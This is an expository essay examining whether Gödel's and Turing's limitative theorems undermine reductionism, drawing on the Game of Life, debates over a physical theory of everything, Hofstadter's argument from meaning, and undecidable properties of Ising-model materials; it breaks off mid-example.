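# Reductionism, Complex Systems and Gödel-Style Limits on Explaining Wholes from Parts

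## What reductionism claims and what the limitative theorems prove

Reductionism can mean any of three views about a thing's parts and their interactions: that they fix what the whole is like, that the whole can be derived from them, or that they explain it best. The associated method is decomposition, which means explaining a system by identifying its parts, what each part does and how they connect. Physicists explain the temperature of a gas this way, through the motion of its molecules, and biologists explain heredity through DNA. Critics reply that organisms, brains and societies are too complex for this method. In support, some cite limitative theorems, which are mathematical results that establish limits on what a formal system can prove or an algorithm can compute. The best known are by Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. Gödel proved in 1931 that any reasonable axiom system for arithmetic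 can neither prove nor disprove some arithmetical statements. Turing proved a few years later that no algorithm can determine in every case whether a computer program will ever stop.

Whether the limitative theorems count against reductionism depends on the version of reductionism and on what the theorems prove under their conditions.

### Three kinds of reductionism

Ontological reductionism is about what exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* starts from the philosopher J. J. C. Smart's influential 1959 formula, under which one thing reduces to another only if it does not exist "over and above" the other. If thoughts reduce to brain states, thoughts are real, because brain states are, but they are nothing beyond brain states. This leaves open whether anyone could work out a thought from a description of a brain.

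In theoretical reductionism, on the model Ernest Nagel published in 1961, one theory reduces to another when its laws follow logically from the other theory's laws. The two theories usually use different terms, so the derivation needs bridge laws to connect them. For example, the mechanics of molecules has no term "temperature", so deriving a law about temperature from it requires a bridge law stating that the temperature of a gas corresponds to the average kinetic energy of its molecules. Philosophers still dispute what a bridge law is. Nagel allowed that it could be a connection of meaning, a convention or an empirical fact.

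The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism in Biology* distinguishes between models of reduction in which one theory follows from another and explanatory models, in which lower-level features explain higher-level ones. On an explanatory model, a physiologist who finds the chemical conditions under which headaches occur has explained headaches, even if there is no theory of headaches to deduce from chemistry.

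Non-reductive physicalists, for example, accept one of these views and reject another. They hold that every mental event is a physical event, but that the categories of psychology do not reduce to those of physics.

In *More Is Different*, the physicist Anderson (1972) made a distinction that is more relevant to the arguments from mathematics. He accepted what he called the reductionist hypothesis, that all ordinary matter obeys the same fundamental laws, but rejected the "constructionist" hypothesis, that someone who has those laws could start from them and rebuild everything else. Einstein had expressed the constructionist ambition when he wrote of wanting laws "from which the cosmos can be built up by pure deduction", which Abbott (2007) quotes in *Reductionism, emergence, and levels of abstractions* as the strict reductionist position. Anderson arranged the sciences in a rough hierarchy,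 with chemistry above many-body physics and cell biology above molecular biology, and argued that each science needs its own concepts even though its objects obey the laws of the one below.

Anderson's worked example begins with ammonia, a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the tip and three hydrogens at the base. That shape should give the molecule a lopsided electric charge, but quantum mechanics rules this out for any state that does not change in time. The molecule meets this requirement by turning inside out about thirty billion times a second. Phosphine, which is twice as heavy, inverts at a tenth of that rate. When Anderson wrote, nobody had observed phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still, invert at a measurable rate, and a sugar molecule of about forty atoms made by a living organism never inverts. The same laws govern all these molecules, but the sugar is sensibly described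 as having a fixed handedness, which gives it less symmetry than the laws have. Anderson's other example is superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some cold materials, which physicists took thirty years to explain after they had all the laws they needed.

I would not read too much into the thirty years.

They are evidence of how hard it is for physicists to think of the right derivation, and the explanation eventually came from laws they already had. Anderson's argument uses no limitative theorem. He calls synthesis from the laws "all but impossible", which is a judgement about practice.

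### Five relations, in a world whose rules nobody disputes

"Reconstructing the whole from the laws" can fail in several ways, and it helps to have an example whose laws are beyond dispute. One is the Game of Life, which the British mathematician John Conway invented in 1970. It runs on an infinite grid of square cells, each live or dead, which all update at once. Let x(p) be 1 if cell p is live and 0 if it is dead, and let N(p) be the number of live cells among its eight neighbours. The game's only law is that p is live in the next generation if and only if N(p) = 3, or x(p) = 1 and N(p) = 2.

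This rule produces moving objects. The glider is a group of five live cells that re-forms one cell further along the diagonal every four generations. Other patterns, called guns, emit gliders at regular intervals, and these streams can be used as signals. Colliding gliders can act as AND, OR and NOT gates, and a block that gliders push back and forth can store a number. These parts are enough to build a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, with a finite control unit and unlimited memory. *Playing Games with Algorithms* records that Paul Rendell constructed one explicitly. Life is therefore a universal system, which means it can carry out any computation given the right starting pattern. According to *What can oracles teach us about the ultimate fate of life?* (2022), it can even simulate every two-dimensional cellular automaton, including itself.

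Five relations between parts and whole come apart here:

- The parts fix the whole. The rule and the starting pattern leave no freedom: two runs from the same start never differ.
- A theory proves the facts about the whole. Take the rule, the starting pattern and some arithmetic as axioms. A fact is provable if a finite derivation ends in it. The R-pentomino, a five-cell pattern, takes 1,103 generations to settle down, and the record of those generations is a proof that it does.
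- One algorithm computes the facts. This relation concerns a whole family of questions. A single program can take any finite pattern and any number t and output generation t, by applying the rule t times.
- The computation is feasible, meaning that it fits into the time and memory that someone could actually have.
- The result is short enough to understand. A printout of 1,103 grids is a complete derivation and teaches a reader very little. "Gliders move diagonally" is one line.

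The positions concern different items on the list. Ontological reductionism is the claim that the parts determine the whole, Nagel's model requires proof, and Anderson's doubts are mostly about feasibility and understanding. The items do not form a strict order, since the line about gliders is easy to understand even where a full calculation would be infeasible.

A recent result shows how far apart the first two relations can be in practice. In *The Ultimate Fate of Life Is Not Shared*, Gan, Li and Zhu (2026) studied which configurations can still occur after arbitrarily many generations. They exhibit two finite patterns, one a quarter-turn of the other, that can each appear at arbitrarily late times but can never appear together in such a configuration, at any distance. Their proof, which uses two computer-checked lemmas, shows that each pattern forces a striped lane to grow in its distant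 ancestors, one vertical and one horizontal. The lanes would have to cross and would require different values at the same cell. Life's rule has fixed this fact since 1970, and although the question is not undecidable, it was hard enough that the proof took 56 years.

### Gödel's two theorems

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference. Gödel's theorems concern any system F that meets three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* states. F must be consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation. It must be effectively axiomatised, meaning that an algorithm can check whether a given statement is an axiom, and so whether a given text is a proof. It must also contain enough arithmetic. Robinson arithmetic, a very weak theory of addition and multiplication, is enough for the first theorem, but the standard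 proofs of the second need a little more. A theory about something other than numbers, such as set theory, qualifies if one can translate that much arithmetic into it.

The first theorem states that the language of every such F contains a statement that F neither proves nor refutes. The second states that F does not prove its own consistency.

The proof starts by giving every formula and every proof a code number, which turns "has a proof in F" into an arithmetical property, Prov. A general construction then produces a sentence G for which F proves the equivalence

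G ↔ ¬Prov(⌜G⌝),

where ⌜G⌝ is the code number of G. Suppose F proved G. Checking a proof is a finite calculation, which F can reproduce, so F would also prove Prov(⌜G⌝). By the equivalence it would then prove ¬G, and F would be inconsistent. So a consistent F does not prove G. To show that F does not prove ¬G either, Gödel needed an assumption somewhat stronger than consistency, and J. Barkley Rosser removed the need for it in 1936 by using a modified sentence. The second theorem comes from carrying out the first half of this argument inside F. That gives a proof in F of "if F is consistent, then G". If F also proved its own consistency it would prove G, which it does not.

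Unprovability in this sense is always relative to a theory. Adding G to F as a new axiom gives a larger system that proves G but has an unprovable sentence of its own. Goodstein's theorem, that certain sequences of whole numbers always end at zero, cannot be proved in Peano arithmetic, the usual axiom system for whole numbers, but mathematicians have proved it by stronger means. Gödel's result does not apply to some substantial theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, the elementary theory of the real numbers with both operations, and elementary Euclidean geometry, each of which settles every statement in its language. A theory can therefore deal with infinitely many objects, even continuous ones, without meeting Gödel's conditions.

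### The halting problem and its relatives

Logicians use "undecidable" in two senses, and mixing them causes much confusion. This report uses it only for an infinite family of yes-or-no questions that no single algorithm answers correctly in every case. The other sense describes a single statement that a theory's axioms neither prove nor refute, which this report calls unprovable in that theory.

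The basic undecidable family is the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Suppose a program H always output the correct answer. Then someone could write a program D that takes the text of any program P and uses H to determine whether P halts when given its own text as input. D loops forever if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "does not halt". When D runs on its own text, it therefore halts if H outputs that it doesn't, and runs forever if H outputs that it halts. H is wrong either way, so no such H exists.

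Rice's theorem extends this result to any property that depends only on a program's input-output behaviour and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide which programs have such a property. *More Really is Different* (2008) gives the example of telling whether a machine squares its input. An algorithm that could do this could also decide whether any program M halts on a given input. The test would use a new program that first runs M on that input, discards the result, and then squares its own input. This new program squares its input if M halts and otherwise never outputs anything. Rice's theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as its length, and it does not rule out proving that a particular program squares its input.

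A third result concerns Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that outputs a given string. It is low for a string of a million zeros and almost certainly high for a record of a million coin tosses. No algorithm computes it for every string. If one did, a short program could go through all strings in order, compute the complexity of each, and output the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. If that program were 10,000 bits long, it would output a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can output, which is a contradiction. Any program that outputs a string gives an upper bound on its complexity, but no general method can determine whether a shorter program exists.

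All this carries over to Life because Life can run programs. Any program can be translated into a starting pattern that dies out if and only if the program halts, so no algorithm can decide for every finite pattern whether it will die out. Abbott makes the same point about whether a pattern reaches a stable state, and concludes that the laws of computation are higher-level laws which do not derive from the rules of the game. This conclusion is too strong as stated, because the undecidability of Life is a theorem that mathematicians prove from the rule together with ordinary mathematics. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) makes a different mistake when it moves from the lack of a formula for the nth generation to the undecidability of a pattern's ultimate fate. The nth generation is always computable, and undecidability arises only when the question sets no limit on the number of generations.

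### From undecidable to unprovable

An undecidable family always contains statements that a given theory cannot prove. Let T be an effectively axiomatised theory that can express, for each finite Life pattern, "this pattern dies out" and "this pattern never dies out", and suppose that T proves no false statements of this kind. If T proved one of the two statements for every pattern, an algorithm could determine whether any given pattern dies out by generating T's proofs one after another until one ended in either statement about that pattern. The search would always finish because a proof exists, and the answer would be right because T proves no false statements of this kind. No such algorithm exists, so for at least one pattern T proves neither statement.

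It must leave infinitely many. If there were only finitely many exceptions, a programmer could store their answers in a table and use the search for the rest.

The assumption that T proves no falsehoods is stronger than consistency. The lecture notes *Computability theory* give the standard example, Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, so is this theory, but its added axiom is false. In *Incompleteness ex machina*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2018) treats the assumption as a minimum requirement for any axioms for mathematics. If the axioms imply that a machine halts, it should halt when run.

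In terms of the five relations, the rule determines the fate of every pattern, but for any such theory there are some patterns whose fate it does not prove.

### Where the theorems stop applying

Any single yes-or-no question has a trivial correct algorithm, either the program that prints "yes" or the one that prints "no", even if nobody knows which. The fate of one particular pattern therefore cannot be undecidable. To apply the halting problem to a system, one has to specify an infinite family of questions, such as one for each starting pattern on the Life grid or one for each input to one universal machine.

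Finite systems fall outside these results for a different reason. A closed deterministic system, with no input from outside and finitely many possible states, must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself from then on, so running it until the first repetition reveals its whole future. Life on a 10-by-10 board with its edges joined has 2¹⁰⁰ states, about 10³⁰. Because that number is finite, simulation can always determine whether a pattern on the board dies out. *Game of Life on Graphs* (2021) makes this argument for any finite network of cells and notes that the number of steps may grow exponentially with the size of the network. A computer that checked a billion states a second would need about forty trillion years to go through all the states of the 10-by-10 board, although most starting patterns settle far sooner. *Playing Games with Algorithms* classes the question of dying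 out as PSPACE-complete when the game must stay inside a region of moderate size. That makes it one of the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and no fast general method is known. The obstacle in finite systems is therefore feasibility rather than computability, and it does not come from Gödel's or Turing's theorems.

If a machine halts, a record of each step of its run proves that it halts, and Robinson arithmetic is strong enough to check that record. So if a theory T that contains Robinson arithmetic leaves open whether a machine halts, the machine never does. Likewise, if T leaves open whether a Life pattern dies out, the pattern never does. This also allows a version of the search argument that needs only consistency. Suppose we run a machine while searching T for a proof that it never halts. If the machine halts, T proves that it halts, so a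 consistent T cannot also prove that it never halts. If T had a proof for every machine that runs forever, the run and the search together would solve the halting problem. Some machine therefore runs forever without T proving that it does.

An unprovable fact of this kind has the form "this never happens", and no finite stretch of observation could establish it either. Other questions need checking case by case, because the negative answer may be the one that finite evidence can establish. Salo and Törmä (2023), in *Structure and computability of preimages in the Game of Life*, proved that no algorithm decides whether a periodic configuration, one that repeats across the grid in both directions, has a predecessor. A "no" answer to this question always has a finite proof, because any configuration without a predecessor contains a finite patch that has none, and a search will find that patch.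 A periodic predecessor, once found, is also easy to verify. The question can therefore be undecidable only because some periodic configurations have predecessors but no periodic ones. Salo and Törmä exhibit such a configuration, with a repeating block of 6,210 by 37,800 cells.

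## Arguments that start from Gödel's theorem itself

Physicists give the name "final theory", or "theory of everything", to a hoped-for set of laws from which all other physical laws would follow. The physicist Steven Weinberg defended this hope on reductionist grounds. As Michael Stöltzner recounts, Weinberg thought that anyone who divides a piece of chalk into smaller and smaller parts can see that the smaller parts contain the more fundamental physics. Several writers have replied that Gödel's first theorem rules a final theory out. Their argument has roughly these steps:

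1. A final theory would be a formal system whose axioms an algorithm can recognise.
2. It would be consistent and would contain enough arithmetic for Gödel's theorem to apply.
3. It would therefore leave some true statement in its own language unproved.
4. Such a statement is a fact that a final theory ought to explain.
5. So no final theory can explain everything.

This dispute is about whether a final theory needs arithmetic and whether an unproved sentence amounts to an unexplained fact. Physicists rarely write their theories as formal systems, but no one in the dispute treats that as important.

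### Jaki's and Hawking's versions

Stanley Jaki, a historian of science, published a version based on Gödel's second theorem, about consistency, rather than the first in his 1966 book *The Relevance of Physics*. He later restated it in *A Late Awakening to Gödel in Physics*. He argued that every advanced physical theory includes arithmetic and that no consistent system with arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so no physical theory can be necessarily true, at least in its mathematical part. He was arguing against the hope that physics will one day show that the universe could not have been otherwise, which would leave a creator no choice.

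Jaki accepts that physicists may formulate a theory that explains every known phenomenon, and denies only that they could know rigorously that it is final. By his account, he told the physicist Murray Gell-Mann this at a conference in 1976, after Gell-Mann had promised a final theory of particles within three years. When Jaki cited Gödel's theorem, Gell-Mann asked whose theorem he meant. A month later Jaki heard that Gell-Mann was telling an audience in Chicago that Gödel's theorem made such a theory impossible to formulate. Jaki thinks that claim is wrong too.

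Unprovable consistency does not imply a lack of necessity. Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency either, but that is no reason to think that 7 + 5 might have been 13. A system's proof of its own consistency would be poor reassurance anyway, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, including that one. Jaki's weaker claim, that physicists can never be sure a theory is final, is right because someone may always discover something new. Jaki also gives this reason, which does not depend on Gödel's theorem.

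Hawking (2002), in *Godel and the End of Physics*, used "complete theory" in a more ambitious sense, to mean rules that would in principle predict the future to arbitrary accuracy from the state of the universe at one time. He began with the view that a physical theory is a mathematical model, so unprovable mathematics would mean unpredictable physics. His example was Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A prime number of wooden blocks cannot form a rectangle with more than one row, so the conjecture implies that any even number of blocks above 2 can be split into two piles that form no such rectangle. Hawking set the example aside because a finite number of trials settles the matter for any given number of blocks.

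He put more weight on self-reference. Physicists and their models are part of the universe they describe, so a physical theory refers to itself, as Gödel's sentence does, and one might expect it to be "either inconsistent or incomplete". He also argued that no model can be arbitrarily detailed, because storing information takes energy, energy has mass, and too much mass in one region collapses into a black hole.

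That is a limit on storage, and a physicist can write down a law without storing the state of everything that obeys it. Newton's law of gravitation takes up one line however many planets there are. The black-hole limit would rule out the complete prediction from inside the universe that Hawking had asked for, but it would not affect the laws. It also weakens the link to Gödel's theorem. If a bounded region can hold only a finite amount of information, it resembles Life on a 10-by-10 board, where the limitative theorems do not apply. And the self-reference in Gödel's proof comes from a theory's ability to express facts about its own proofs in arithmetic, which does not depend on whether the theorists are inside the universe they describe. Hawking ends by appealing to "the analogy of Godel's theorem", which correctly describes the link as an analogy.

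A later paper, *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and universal physics theories* (2019), develops the argument from self-reference and adds that incompleteness implies non-determinism, meaning that the theory cannot predict the outcomes of some processes. The Game of Life is a counterexample, since it is deterministic but has patterns whose eventual behavior a given theory cannot prove.

### How much arithmetic physics needs

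The cosmologist John Barrow questioned the premise about arithmetic. Physicists use a great deal of mathematics, but describing nature may require only a decidable part of it. A theory is decidable if a single algorithm can determine, for every statement in the theory's language, whether it can be proved in the theory.

Alfred Tarski's theory of the real numbers is of this kind. Its language has addition, multiplication, "less than", and the phrases "there is a number" and "for all numbers". For example, there is a number x with x² + bx + c = 0 exactly when b² − 4c ≥ 0, a condition that doesn't mention x. Tarski found a procedure that similarly removes "there is" and "for all" from every statement in the language. If the statement has no unspecified letters like b and c, the procedure ends with a comparison between particular numbers, such as 1 < 4, which anyone can check.

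The real numbers are easier to deal with than the whole numbers, even though they include them, because this language has no formula that picks the whole numbers out. Any set of real numbers that it can define consists of finitely many points and intervals, whereas the whole numbers are infinitely many separate points. *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026) uses this result to motivate "tame" mathematics for physics, in which definable objects keep such finiteness properties. How far one can extend the language is partly unknown. Tarski conjectured that the theory stays decidable if one adds exponentiation, but nobody has proved it.

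Waves are a difficulty for Barrow's suggestion. Adding the sine function over the whole real line to Tarski's theory makes it possible to define the whole numbers, using the points where sin(πx) = 0, so Gödel's theorem applies again. A sine wave confined to a bounded region has only finitely many zeros and does not cause this problem. Computers raise a similar difficulty, since any theory that can describe machines with unlimited memory can express the halting problem. Barrow's suggestion therefore works for a final theory that covers only bounded systems, or one whose language cannot express questions about arbitrarily large ones. Current physics has neither restriction. Even a decidable theory might be impractical to use, because the known procedures for deciding statements in Tarski's theory can need a number of steps that grows doubly exponentially with the statement's length.

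In *What Do Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?* (Wolchover, 2026), the physicist Claus Kiefer says he thinks the continuum is the problem. Standard set theory neither proves nor refutes the continuum hypothesis, which says that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Kiefer argues that a final theory should leave nothing undecided, and that space and time should therefore consist of separate points, no more numerous than the whole numbers. That would keep the continuum hypothesis out of physics but not incompleteness, since Gödel's theorem starts with the whole numbers and Life's grid is already discrete. Keeping incompleteness out would require a finite number of points. Kiefer also assumes that a final theory must decide every statement, which is what his argument has to establish.

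### Unproved sentences and physical facts

In *The nature and significance of Gödel’s incompleteness theorems*, Feferman (2006) accepted that if the final theory contains arithmetic, it will leave some statements of arithmetic undecided. He was answering the physicist Freeman Dyson, who had argued that the laws of physics include the rules for doing mathematics, so physics must be as inexhaustible as mathematics. Feferman replied that the undecided statements imply nothing about the specifically physical laws, which could still be complete. He quoted his fellow logician Torkel Franzén, who made the same point by allowing for a complete theory of "stars, ghosts and cats", provided that its claims about them cannot be interpreted as statements about the natural numbers.

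Feferman also looked at the mathematics that physicists use. All of it can be formalized in standard set theory, and he conjectured that it can even be formalized in a system that proves no arithmetical statements beyond those provable in Peano arithmetic. So there is little sign that physicists need new axioms.

Franzén's proviso is harder to satisfy than it looks, because people can build machines whose behavior depends on arithmetic. Chow (2008), in *Godel's First Incompleteness Theorem as it possibly relates to Physics*, imagines a computer-controlled nuclear bomb that will blow up the world if the computer finds a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Suppose the final theory neither proves nor refutes the hypothesis. Then there is no counterexample, since the theory could verify one and so refute the hypothesis. An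 ideal bomb that never wears out will therefore never explode, but the theory does not prove that it won't.

For each moment, however, the theory gives the state of the computer and shows that the bomb has not gone off. It lacks only a single proof that covers all moments at once, and Chow sees no reason why that should alarm a physicist. In the same exchange, Kreinovich (2008) argued that physicists want to predict particular events, whereas Gödel's theorem concerns statements with "all" or "some" in them. That is mostly right, but physicists do sometimes ask about unlimited times or sizes, such as whether orbits will stay stable forever or what happens to a material as its size grows indefinitely.

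*Unpredictability, undecidability, and uncomputability* (2020) replies more simply that one can always add an axiom answering the undecided question, and that in physics a measurement could supply the answer. This would work for the value of a physical constant but not for the bomb, because no amount of waiting shows that it will never explode.

The philosopher Richard Zach, in a review of Franzén's book, agrees that incompleteness concerns the arithmetical part of a physical theory in the first instance. But he thinks Franzén passed too quickly over the legitimate question of what counts as a physical statement and which physical statements a "complete" theory should prove. Zach's example of a more careful use of Gödel's theorem is a dispute about Hartry Field's *Science Without Numbers* (1980). Field rewrote a theory of gravitation so that it referred only to space-time points and the relations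 between them. He claimed that adding mathematics to such a theory yields no new physical conclusions. Stewart Shapiro replied in 1983 that space-time points can encode arithmetic, so the theory has its own Gödel sentence. The theory can't prove this sentence, which is only about space-time points, but one can prove it after adding set theory. Field's claim is therefore false if a theory's conclusions are the statements it proves, though it still stands if they are the statements that must be true whenever the theory is.

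Tulenheimo (2008) applied the same distinction to the theory of everything. If its builders want an algorithm that lists all truths about the universe, Gödel's theorem should alarm them. But they might instead want a theory that describes the universe so exactly that no differently structured world fits it. Such a theory exists for the whole numbers. If the principle of induction covers every set of numbers, not only the sets that a formula can define, then all structures that satisfy the axioms have the same form. Every arithmetical statement then has a fixed truth value, although no algorithm can list all the true ones. In a passage in *Gödel's Theorem*, Jaakko Hintikka calls this kind of exact description "descriptive completeness" and points out that Gödel's result does not directly affect it.

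Barrow made a related distinction between laws and their outcomes. Physicists searching for laws want to find a pattern, perhaps a single symmetry, and he saw no reason why incompleteness should stop them from finding it. But he expected it to limit what they can derive about complicated outcomes. In Conway's Game of Life, the one-line rule is already the final theory, and incompleteness limits only what can be derived from it.

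### Reduction as provability

Vojinović (2015), in *Reductionism, emergence, and burden of proof (part II)*, directs Gödel's theorem at ontological reductionism itself. He sorts the axioms of any quantitative theory into five groups: logic, set theory, the physical quantities and how to observe them, the range in which the theory holds, and the laws of motion. His argument then goes as follows:

1. One theory reduces to another if and only if all its axioms are theorems of the other, allowing for approximation.
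2. Every physical theory meets Gödel's conditions, so any candidate for the fundamental theory leaves some true statements unproved.
3. Each of these statements corresponds to a strongly emergent phenomenon, because a theory that has it as an axiom does not reduce to the candidate.
4. Ontological reductionism requires a fundamental theory to which everything reduces.
5. So ontological reductionism fails.

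A strongly emergent property does not follow, even in principle, from all the facts about the parts. Vojinović instead counts as strongly emergent whatever the fundamental theory does not prove. By that standard the Game of Life has many strongly emergent properties, even though its rule and starting pattern determine every cell in every generation. This problem arises because he defines ontological reductionism as reducibility to some theory. He says that most definitions in the literature amount to this in practice, but Smart's formula, that the whole is nothing over and above the parts, does not refer to theories or proofs.

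The claim about emergence also fails on Vojinović's own terms. He notes that the two theories being compared usually share the same logic and set theory. If so, a Gödel sentence that quantum mechanics cannot prove because of its arithmetic is not an axiom of chemistry either, and it does not prevent chemistry from reducing to quantum mechanics. To make the reduction fail, one has to invent a version of chemistry with an extra axiom of arithmetic that no chemist uses.

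His main example of strong emergence is the arrow of time, the difference between past and future in large-scale processes. Without using Gödel's theorem, he argues that this difference does not follow from the behaviour of individual particles, so physicists have to postulate it, for instance as a condition on the Big Bang. They may have to, but laws that work equally well in both directions need a starting state to yield a direction, just as Life's rule needs a starting pattern, and a starting state is a fact about the parts.

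Vojinović anticipates the reply that a theory could have all the infinitely many missing truths as axioms. He compares it to a theory with eight gods who affect physical events through uncomputable functions, and objects that allowing such theories would mean allowing anything. The comparison is unfair, since the true statements of arithmetic form one definite set, and adding them as axioms introduces no new influence on physical events. He is right that no physicist could use such a theory, because no algorithm can recognise its axioms. That matters if reduction has to be something that people carry out. He also reasonably demands that anyone who claims to have derived one theory from another produce the derivation, though this demand doesn't depend on Gödel's theorem.

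### Hofstadter's argument from meaning

Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) brought the theorem to a popular audience, Huber-Dyson recalls in *A Talk with Verena Huber-Dyson*. Hofstadter used the theorem to argue about explanation and did not claim that physics is incomplete. He was struck by how one finds out that the Gödel sentence has no proof.

He prepares his readers with a puzzle about strings of the letters M, I and U. The player starts with MI and tries to produce MU using four moves: add a U to a string that ends in I, double everything after the M, replace III with U, or delete UU. Producing more strings can never show that the task is impossible, because there is always another to try, but counting the I's can. MI has one I. The second move doubles the count, the third lowers it by three, and the other two don't change it, so the count can never become a multiple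 of three. MU has zero I's, and zero is a multiple of three, so it can't be produced.

Gödel's coding makes it possible to reason about proofs in a similar way. Suppose the symbol "0" has the code 1 and "=" has the code 2. To code a formula, one raises the primes 2, 3, 5 and so on to the codes of its successive symbols and multiplies the results. The formula "0 = 0" becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Every whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so anyone can recover the formula from 90. A proof is a sequence of formulas, so the same method can turn it into one enormous number. The statement "m codes a proof of the formula with code n" then expresses a relation between two numbers, just as "m is a multiple of n" does.

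The sentence that refers to itself needs one more step, which Hofstadter calls "arithmoquining" after the philosopher W. V. Quine. Some formulas contain a blank, such as "x is even". Let d(n) be the code of the sentence that one gets by taking the formula with code n and putting the number n in its blank. Now take this formula:

"No number codes a proof of the sentence with code d(x)."

It has a code too, which we can call u. Putting u in the blank gives the Gödel sentence G:

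"No number codes a proof of the sentence with code d(u)."

The sentence with code d(u) is G itself, by the definition of d. As plain arithmetic, G is the claim that no number stands in a certain complicated relation to a certain huge number. A reader who knows the code can also read G as "G has no proof", and can then see in a few lines why a consistent system does not prove it.

Hofstadter's argument, in steps, is this:

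1. The formal system works only by manipulating symbols, without regard to what they mean.
2. No derivation in the system ends in G, and going through derivations one after another never gives the reason.
3. The meaning of G under the code does give the reason.
4. Brains are like this, because neurons follow local rules and ideas are patterns at a higher level.
5. So some facts about minds may have explanations only at the higher level.

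In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he said explicitly that Gödel's proof suggests this conclusion but does not prove it. His candidates were consciousness and free will. *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007) goes further and describes the meaning of the sentence as if it could act on the symbols, in a kind of downward causation.

### A higher level or another axiom

The meaning of G does not by itself explain why the system cannot prove G. If the system were inconsistent, it would prove G, even though G would still mean the same thing. The explanation also needs the assumption that the system is consistent, which can be written in the system's own symbols. Since the system already proves "if this system is consistent, then G", adding the assumption as an axiom gives a larger system that proves G by ordinary symbol manipulation. A computer can check that proof without understanding what G means.

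Hofstadter's example therefore shows that one set of axioms is too weak, but not that anything is wrong with the level of symbols.

A good defense of Hofstadter is that the old system is equally compatible with the new axiom and its negation, so symbol manipulation within it gives no reason to choose one over the other. Mathematicians choose consistency because they understand what the system is for and believe its axioms. This fairly describes how people find and justify axioms. But the fact to be explained, that no derivation ends in G, is still a fact about strings, and the axioms and rules completely determine it.

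The comparison with brains has a further weakness. G is a statement that something never happens in any derivation, whereas a person's decision to cancel a trip is one event at one time. Given the governing laws and a complete description of the neurons and everything that affects them, a long enough calculation would predict that event (or its probability, if the laws involve chance). Nothing in the example corresponds to the missing axiom. A follower of Hofstadter could say that the neural description leaves out consciousness, but that would need an argument about consciousness, which Gödel's proof does not contain.

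A different example in *I Am a Strange Loop* supports him better. He imagines a network of toppling dominoes that tests whether 641 is prime, with one stretch that falls only if the network finds a divisor. An onlooker asks why a particular domino in that stretch never falls. The answer "because its neighbour never hit it" is true but not much help. The onlooker wanted the explanation "because 641 is prime". The account in terms of individual dominoes is complete, but the higher-level explanation is better. The same is true of the MU puzzle, where counting the I's replaces infinitely many strings with one number that a simple program could track.

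Gödel also pointed out in 1936 that stronger systems can have far shorter proofs of statements that weaker systems already prove. In 1971 Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski proved that if a system like Gödel's gains any axiom it does not already prove, some of its old theorems get shorter proofs, and no computable function bounds how much shorter. Such a theorem has a proof in the original system, but the proof may be too long for anyone to write down. This seems a closer model of what Hofstadter thought about minds than G is. On this reading, his thesis is about feasibility and understanding, and a reductionist who holds that the parts determine the whole can accept it.

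### Whether incompleteness limits neuroscience

Neuroscientists could still run into Gödel's theorem in their own work. Buechner (2009), in *Are the Gödel incompleteness theorems limitative results for the neurosciences?*, treats the incompleteness theorems as independence results, which show that certain axioms neither prove nor refute a statement. He connects them with independence results in set theory, where the standard example is the continuum hypothesis. He argues that neuroscience may well avoid these limits, and that molecular, systems and synthetic biology may too.

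If incompleteness is understood as independence, showing that it limits neuroscience would require someone to specify axioms for a theory of the brain and then find a statement about brains that the axioms neither prove nor refute and that neuroscientists want to settle. Nobody has done either. Typical questions in the field, such as which cells store a memory or how a drug changes their firing, concern finite systems over limited periods. Even in arithmetic, Feferman said in 2006, nobody had shown any unsolved problem of prior mathematical interest, such as Goldbach's conjecture, to be independent of Peano arithmetic. Neuroscience may well avoid incompleteness, but one can't claim much more than that, because a future theory of the brain could contain an interesting independent statement.

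A better-known argument concerns whether minds are machines. In Buechner's summary, J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that any machine meant to simulate the whole human mind has a Gödel sentence that human beings can prove true but the machine cannot. Roger Penrose later took up Lucas's case.

The biologist Alfred Gierer accepted that physics applies fully to the brain, but conjectured that there may be no comprehensive algorithm linking physical brain states to mental states, because a finite world allows only a finite amount of information processing. If both kinds of state are finite in number and the physical state fixes the mental one, a table linking them exists in principle, and an algorithm could look up the answer. The limit he proposed for neuroscience is therefore on what anyone could discover or compute with the resources of a finite world.

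## Materials whose large-scale properties no general method can derive

Chow's bomb used a computer to connect a question about numbers to a physical event. Physicists have made the same connection without a separate computer by designing a material that does the computing. They choose its interactions so that its lowest-energy state records a computation and a measurable property depends on whether that computation halts. No method can derive this property from the interactions in every case, because such a method would solve the halting problem, which is undecidable.

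Mile Gu, Christian Weedbrook, Álvaro Perales and Michael Nielsen used this idea in *More Really is Different* to strengthen Anderson's case. They concluded that laws about some large-scale properties of matter cannot follow from the laws of its parts, and that a theory of everything might therefore not explain all natural phenomena.

### A magnet that computes

Their material is the Ising model, which physicists invented to describe magnets and now also apply to gases, neural activity and flocking. Each point x of a square grid has a spin s(x), which is 0 or 1 and interacts only with its four neighbours. The energy of a configuration is

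H = Σ c(x,y) s(x) s(y) + Σ M(x) s(x),

where c(x,y) is the strength of the interaction between two neighbours and M(x) is the external magnetic field at x. A ground state is a configuration with the lowest possible energy. In a periodic lattice the same block of interactions repeats everywhere, like a wallpaper pattern, so a finite description can specify an infinite lattice.

Energy can do the work of a logic gate. A NAND gate outputs 0 if both its inputs are 1, and otherwise outputs 1. Take three spins a, b and c with the energy

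E = 3 − 2a − 2b − 3c + ab + 2ac + 2bc.

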